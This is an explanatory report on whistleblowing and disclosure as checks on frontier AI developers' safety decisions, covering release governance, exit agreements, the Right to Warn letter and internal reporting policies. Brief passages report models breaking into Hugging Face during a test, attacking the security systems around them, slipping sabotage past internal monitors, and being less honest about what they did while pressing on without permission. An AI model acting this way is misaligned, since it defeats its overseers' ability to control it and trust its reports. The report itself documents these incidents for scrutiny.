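# Whistleblowing and public disclosure as checks on AI developers' safety decisions

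## Who makes safety decisions at AI developers and who can check them

Whistleblowing and public disclosure are two ways for people outside an AI company to learn how safe its systems are. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several US state laws set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 computing operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

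A model of this kind can write software, find flaws in other people's software and answer hard questions in virology. The same skills could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a model might also act against its developer's instructions. So before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds protections and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Laws in California and the European Union now regulate parts of this process, but the developer still makes the decision, and most of the evidence stays inside the company. A whistleblower, meaning a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, may be one of the few people who can recognize that a decision went wrong.

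### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company documented it extensively. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training computers. One large paused run did not restart until 28 August.

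On the night of 6 August, after tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the top level on OpenAI's scale, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

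In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the training data had included material from the test. Its researchers therefore built a new version from 20 newer serious flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

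Astra needed stronger safeguards, so OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a test of attempts to trick the models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also added software that checks the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop it, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

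Staff usually get a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's internal step as including an alignment test (roughly, of whether a model acts as people want) that could block use by staff, followed by a period of restricted use.

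OpenAI dropped the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in September. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to press on without permission. OpenAI has since proposed an earlier checkpoint in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

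### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the chain of command behind these steps. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and the results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing first. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. It can then recommend release, request more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.

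OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

The committee's strength as a check depends a good deal on what it is told. When OpenAI set it up as an independent committee, the company's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and said that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. The directors can ask for more information, but they have to know what to ask for. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations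 "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves open how often either body looks at one.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The current policy gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose the company's directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on "marginal" risk, the danger the company adds to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and that it approves the choice of reviewers.

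### What outsiders can read

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it requires before going further. OpenAI has two, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, and that framework counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage among severe harms. Outsiders can learn from such documents what the company has promised and who is supposed to decide, which gives them a standard for judging its later conduct. It is much harder for them to tell whether the company kept to the rules for a given model. The rules also leave a lot to judgement, since OpenAI decides on the "totality of available evidence" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

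Developers also revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. But on 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was in progress, with Astra already close to the Critical threshold.

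A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks. Cards can include unfavourable findings. In Astra's, OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. But OpenAI published the card on the day of release, too late for readers to object beforehand. The developer also chooses what goes into a card, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, an error that readers of the original card had little chance of spotting. According to GovAI, Anthropic's newer Risk Reports go further than a card because they include an estimate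 of overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing.

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. One of them, the biosecurity group SecureBio, prompted OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, although test versions of earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. With the normal protections on, the model had refused throughout.

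However, SecureBio had only sixteen weekdays, and only seven with the versions that OpenAI put forward for launch. By signing the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, OpenAI accepted a recommendation that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers.

Evaluators face other limits. Failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove its absence, and finding one shows only the minimum a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model of 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the institute thinks its real abilities are probably greater.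 The institute tested versions without the public guardrails, so its result measures what the model can do, which is more than an ordinary user would get from it.

Developers also largely decide what access outsiders get. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it deems that a release warrants deeper tests, and then only "when available and feasible". It has since widened access, signing agreements in November 2026 with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers as part of the access they may have. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises the terms OpenAI had published in September, which still include an agreed scope for each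 evaluation, legal and security limits on access, and protection of confidential information in whatever the evaluators publish.

### What stays inside

The developer knows every test result, how long its staff had for testing, which objections its leaders overruled and what went wrong. Outsiders see mainly what it publishes. OpenAI, for example, commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the capability results and its reasons for a release, but not how long testers had or what its advisory group recommended. Employees may ask for a summary of that recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. If the chief executive released a model against the group's advice, many employees could therefore find out, but the public might never hear of it.

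California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An ordinary reader cannot check that number. It can even be unclear which safety teams a company has. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

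Information crosses the gap by four routes:

- An employee can make an internal report, raising the concern with a manager, a company channel or the board. The information then travels upward but stays within the company unless somebody passes it on.
- An employee can go to an authority such as a regulator or a state attorney general, who may be able to demand documents that the public cannot see.
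- A current or former employee can speak publicly, or can leak, which means passing on confidential information without the company's permission, often anonymously.
- The company can disclose the matter itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or an outside investigator can publish what it finds.

### Breaking the law and creating a danger

Suppose an engineer learns that her company has published a false statement about a catastrophic risk, which state AI laws define roughly as a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. In California, the company may well have broken the law, and she can cite the statute. Now suppose instead that the safety team asked for a month of testing and got a week, and the chief executive accepted the risk and released the model. If no law or published commitment set the length of testing, she may have no violation to report, however dangerous she thinks the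 model is.

Kodama and Chen explain that California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation from retaliation, meaning dismissal or other punishment for making the report. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing risk, and the danger must be specific, substantial and of a catastrophic kind.

In California, a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. But the company writes the framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets the California law, and it is less clear whether departing from its Preparedness Framework alone would break any statute. Releasing a model against the Safety Advisory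 Group's advice would not depart from the Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive the power to do so. An employee who objected to such a release would be reporting a danger rather than a breach of the framework, and would have to persuade somebody that the chief executive had misjudged the risk.

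## Why employees report a concern or stay silent

An employee who thinks that the chief executive has misjudged a risk can expect a hard argument and an uncertain result. Whether she starts the argument depends partly on what she could lose by it. One simple way to compare the two sides is to assume that she speaks when

p × V > r × L

Here p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, V is the value she puts on that change, r is the chance of retaliation, and L is what retaliation would cost her. To measure both V and L in dollars, V can be the amount of her own money she would give up to have the problem fixed.

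In an example with invented numbers, an engineer would give up $2 million to have a danger fixed and thinks a report has a 10% chance of getting it fixed, so reporting is worth $200,000 to her. If she sees a 20% chance of losing $500,000 in salary and shares, her expected loss is $100,000, and she reports. If the company can also cancel $2 million of shares she has already earned, her possible loss rises to $2.5 million and her expected loss to $500,000, so she stays silent, although the danger has not changed. She would then report only if she put the chance of retaliation below 8%, which is $200,000 divided by $2.5 million.

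The table works through some other changes, with V at $2 million throughout.

| Situation | p | r | L | p × V | r × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 10% | 20% | $0.5m | $200,000 | $100,000 | Speaks |
| Ordinary job, strict confidentiality terms | 4% | 20% | $0.75m | $80,000 | $150,000 | Silent |
| Revocable equity | 10% | 20% | $2.5m | $200,000 | $500,000 | Silent |
| Revocable equity, legal protection | 10% | 6% | $2.5m | $200,000 | $150,000 | Speaks |
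| Revocable equity, anonymous report | 4% | 4% | $2.5m | $80,000 | $100,000 | Silent |
| Revocable equity, colleagues join in | 30% | 20% | $2.5m | $600,000 | $500,000 | Speaks |

Equity mostly affects L. An employee who loses her job normally keeps her vested shares, the ones she has already earned, and loses the rest. She has much more at stake if the company can take back vested shares too. Speaking out can also cost her money even if nobody retaliates. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, and a damaging disclosure before then could reduce the value of her own shares and those of her friends at work.

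Confidentiality terms raise L, because the company might sue. They may also lower p, because a journalist or regulator has only the engineer's word if she cannot show anyone a document.

A law against retaliation lowers r, the employee's estimate of the chance of retaliation, if employers expect courts to enforce it. It lowers L, her estimate of the loss from retaliation, if she could win back pay. Neither estimate changes if she has never heard of the law or does not trust it. Anonymity also lowers r, though it may not hide her well in a team of five people. The recipient of an anonymous report may also be unable to ask follow-up questions or judge how much the sender knows.

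When colleagues also speak up, a report is harder to dismiss, which raises p, and the company has more difficulty singling anyone out. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly over the dangers of AI, one of his colleagues wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". The Irish Times found that staff at several companies were meeting to organise, and that some had begun urging top executives to pause development. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had called for a collective slowdown that July.

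All four terms in the inequality are guesses, and V measures what the change is worth to the employee, which may be a tiny part of what it is worth to the public. The inequality also leaves out other influences on the decision. When twenty people know about the same problem, each may wait for another to take the risk. Some people also report a concern because they think it is their duty, even when p is close to zero.

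An unhappy employee can also leave, rather than report a concern or do nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. He argued that loyalty delays exit and makes voice more likely, because an attached member would rather fix the organisation than leave it. Managers also have more reason to listen to someone who could credibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain, and those who care most about quality may go first.

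AI researchers can leave a developer relatively easily because other developers compete to hire them. If the most worried researchers leave, those who stay may be less inclined to object to the next release. But a former employee can criticise the company in public without risking their job. For several years, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that former employees who did so risked a very large financial loss.

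### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on the online forum LessWrong that he had resigned because he worried the company was putting speed ahead of safety. The fullest account of what followed is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. On 11 May, Kokotajlo disclosed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He said the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million.

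Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms at Vox. In the passage that Willison quotes from her report, the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The blogger Hasnain quotes a separation letter that Piper obtained, which gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity units.

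Retaliation normally follows a disclosure, if it comes at all, but under the exit agreement an employee who refused to sign faced the loss immediately, before disclosing anything. As far as Kokotajlo could tell, r was close to 1. With $2 million at stake and a 10% chance of changing anything, the inequality would hold only for a person who valued the change at more than $20 million. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company but was not yet sure what he would want to say. A sense of duty probably explains his refusal to sign better than expected gain does.

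The secrecy term also prevented researchers who were deciding whether to sign from finding out who had refused or what had happened to them. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by AIWI, everybody before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about it.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

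Piper then published leaked documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled the equity, and that Piper found sweeping powers over the equity in those papers. Altman may not have read or remembered those passages, but he did approve the papers. Business Insider also quotes Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

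OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing terms, except where the obligation was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cite, but only five had publicly confirmed their release when AIWI wrote. Kokotajlo remained under the ordinary confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

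Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Both companies changed their own practice, but other developers could still write the same terms into their contracts.

### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 4 June 2024) argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not oversee those companies effectively. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they did not cover dangers that involved no illegal activity.

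Of the 13 signatories, eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to put his name to the letter while still working at a company that it concerned. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
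2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

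The signatories added a condition to the fourth principle that employees should use a company's anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline and the new Safety and Security Committee. Google did not respond to journalists. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments.

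One objection to such principles is that employees might give away trade secrets, the confidential information that gives a company an edge over its competitors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, reply that a warning need not contain any. How a company tests a model might be a trade secret, but the finding that the model is dangerous may not be. If an employee does need secret material to prove her case, she can give it to officials without revealing it to competitors. This is a good answer for reports to a regulator, but it does not settle what an employee should do under the fourth principle, when she has tried the other processes and is now speaking publicly. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, which leaves the employee to judge what is necessary.

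Security is a harder problem because if an employee explains exactly how to get past a model's protections, an attacker can use the explanation before the company has fixed anything. The signatories made an explicit exception for intellectual property but none for dangerous technical details. Wilson and colleagues propose exceptions for national security and private disclosure to the authorities. An employee can also often warn people that a safeguard fails without publishing the method, although the warning is then harder to check.

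Some concerns are false alarms. An engineer may see one bad test result and not know that another team has fixed the cause. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of clarity around what is an actual safety concern". The inequality also implies that if r × L falls, people will speak at a lower p, when they are less sure of their facts. Whistleblower laws typically deal with this by requiring reasonable cause to believe the allegation. The signatories set no such standard, but sending concerns to a board or an expert body first would catch some mistakes before they reached the public. A company would still have to spend time on mistaken concerns, but that seems a modest burden if the alternative is missing a serious one.

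The later careers of the named signatories are mildly encouraging for anyone worried about blacklisting. According to AIWI, Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Ziegler and William Saunders, another former OpenAI engineer, now work at Anthropic. But they were prominent researchers with powerful supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so a junior engineer could not count on the same treatment.

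### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A few weeks after the letter, one or more anonymous whistleblowers took OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a 1 July 2024 letter to the SEC's chair that referred to a formal complaint and urged the agency to enforce its rules quickly and aggressively. The Washington Post obtained the material from a source in Congress. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, calls the contracts an illegal barrier between employees and federal regulators.

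According to Wilson and colleagues, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts contained onerous non-disparagement clauses, made employees waive the rewards Congress had intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule prohibits companies from obstructing reports to the agency, so the terms could violate it even if OpenAI never enforced them.

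The whistleblowers also argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, on this theory, employees of a company that had made no public safety commitments would have nothing to report.

Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's policies appeared to have "a chilling effect" on whistleblowers, and wrote to the company that he was concerned its agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. Five other senators asked Altman to confirm that the company had removed any terms it could use to punish employees for raising concerns. OpenAI has said that it does not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement, and the whistleblowing policy it published in October 2024 recognises a right to report to bodies such as the SEC. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

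### A lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Two years later, a similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in London. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to a contract clause in October 2026. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, posted the text from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said that it banned criticism forever, with no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had raised the clause formally in September, without result. Some current staff then found the same wording in their own contracts.

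British law voids a contract term where it would stop a legally protected disclosure. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its clause restricting disclosure against people who leave. Google has since removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires, but not from existing contracts. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was to intimidate people. Wilkins (2026) also reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees had signed as a condition of getting the job.

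An unenforceable clause can still keep an employee silent because r in the inequality is her own estimate. To disregard it, she would have to know the law, trust her reading of it and be willing to defend that reading against Google's lawyers. Outsiders can misjudge such terms too. In January 2026, the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Google 7 points out of 10 for whether its agreements left room for safety whistleblowing. Meta and xAI got zero because they had disclosed no such protections.

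### Who reports in other industries and what happens to them

The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributes 17% of detections to employees, 10% to auditors and 7% to the SEC, even though detecting fraud is much closer to the job of auditors and the SEC.

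In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result. If r were 82%, the engineer in the ordinary job would face an expected loss of $410,000, about twice what speaking is worth to her. That rate is probably too high for someone who only raises a concern with her manager, because the economists could study only frauds that came to light, and the named employees had accused their companies of serious misconduct.

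Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But a warning that an AI model is dangerous usually recovers no money, so the employee may have no share to claim.

The SEC also pays for information that leads to successful enforcement. It made awards to 108 people in its 2021 fiscal year, most of them insiders. More than three quarters of the insiders had first raised the matter internally, or understood that supervisors or compliance staff already knew. This is good evidence that rewards don't send everybody straight to the government. The award figures don't measure how often internal reports work, because an employee whose company fixed the problem had less reason to contact the SEC and would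 rarely have received an award.

Whistleblowers with legal protection can still wait years for a resolution. Wilson and colleagues describe John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower whose retaliation complaint spent nearly four years with federal investigators. Another three years passed before his deposition, and he died by suicide while it was under way. After a second whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died, ten more Boeing employees came forward. Each had seen safety hazards but had not known about the others, which had made it easier for the company to dismiss them separately.

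Fear of reporting misconduct is common among workers in general. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that a third of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting it. More than 40% did not know about government programmes that offer whistleblowers confidentiality, protection and rewards. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject, and respondents may have overestimated or underestimated their own willingness to report.

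### What AI workers say

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the results of a survey by Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. Both are forms of L, and blacklisting would still affect the employee after she left the company.

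The 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. The survey covered "AI workers", a far larger group than the staff who test the most capable models, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer it. The question also included concerns about capability and accuracy, so it would count someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass as well as someone who hid a serious danger. Researchers at the University of Manchester also concluded in 2026 that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. They plan to test this in a larger survey.

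Wilson and colleagues quote from an earlier anonymous survey of AI employees but leave its numerical results for a later publication. One respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another had not known of any way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

Subtle retaliation is hard to count, and colleagues may be unable to tell whether even an open dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections, while she denies the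 discrimination. A colleague who cannot tell which account is true may still raise her estimate of r, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals of October 2026 may have had the same effect.

AIWI has designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with ethics approval from Coventry University. The survey includes questions about details only an insider would know, to keep outsiders from answering. Participation is voluntary, and respondents may skip any question, including which company employs them. The most frightened employees may therefore stay away, and the most dissatisfied may be keen to answer, so the results will be more useful for identifying obstacles to reporting than for measuring how common they are.

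AIWI have also collected the stories of people who did speak, six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones from AI and other large technology companies. AIWI found that most of them raised the concern inside the company first and usually went outside only after that failed.

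## Reporting a concern inside the company

When an employee reports a concern inside the company, someone has to receive it, investigate and decide whether to act. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how it does this. A useful case for following its process is the engineer from the earlier example, whose safety team asked for a month of testing and got a week before the chief executive released the model.

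### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, or a danger to health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

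Employees can report misconduct to a manager, the legal department, human resources, the security investigators or Compliance, the team that oversees the whole process. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company then takes these steps:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and passes any credible allegation to an investigating team, typically from Compliance, employee relations or security. If the allegation is serious, it may also notify the board's Audit Committee.
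3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. The reporter gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances, and hears about the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow. After some complaints, including those about retaliation, the company may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

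OpenAI asks employees to raise AI safety concerns first in ordinary discussion with colleagues, who know the context. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance and subject experts then review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that involves the right people, or they may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended, but the policy gives no deadline.

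If the engineer reported the shortened testing as a gap in the launch process, compliance would find that the chief executive had the authority to release the model and knew that testing had lasted a week. It could then close the review without anyone deciding whether a week was enough. Her report would be much more likely to succeed if the chief executive had not known, because the review is meant to catch decisions made without enough information.

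It can also be hard to tell which process applies. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its safety policies is misconduct. An employee who learns that a required test never took place may not know whether someone skipped it on purpose, and that could determine whether her report leads to a formal investigation.

OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line, and that it can send the user questions through the line without learning who they are. Users could still reveal their identity by mentioning something that only a few people knew.

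### What the other developers have published

Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a forum where employees can suggest safety improvements.

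Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Google's Code of Conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against staff and contractors. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but does not link to it. Meta says it is also writing a procedure for reporting AI risks confidentially and anonymously. Those reports would eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

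xAI has said that its employees may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked why it kept its whistleblowing policy private, xAI answered that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". Other developers' policies also apply mainly to their own staff, so this is not much of a reason.

### The campaign and the grades

In 2025, AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* defines two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes the policy itself, including who may report, who investigates, how long the process takes and whether the promises are legally enforceable. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of whistleblowers later left. When the campaign began,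 OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI compared that had a public policy. Anthropic published its policy afterwards. In AIWI's comparison, none of the six reaches Level 2.

AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, since these contain no trade secrets. Companies in other industries already publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Better-run companies may simply attract more reports, so the study doesn't prove that reporting reduced the fines, but it does give good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign.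 If nobody uses a hotline, employees may not trust it. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training.

The Future of Life Institute scores the policies themselves from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of the criteria from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. They cover reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, oversight of the system and AI safety. The table gives some of the July 2026 scores, which use evidence up to 3 June.

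| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person or team receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
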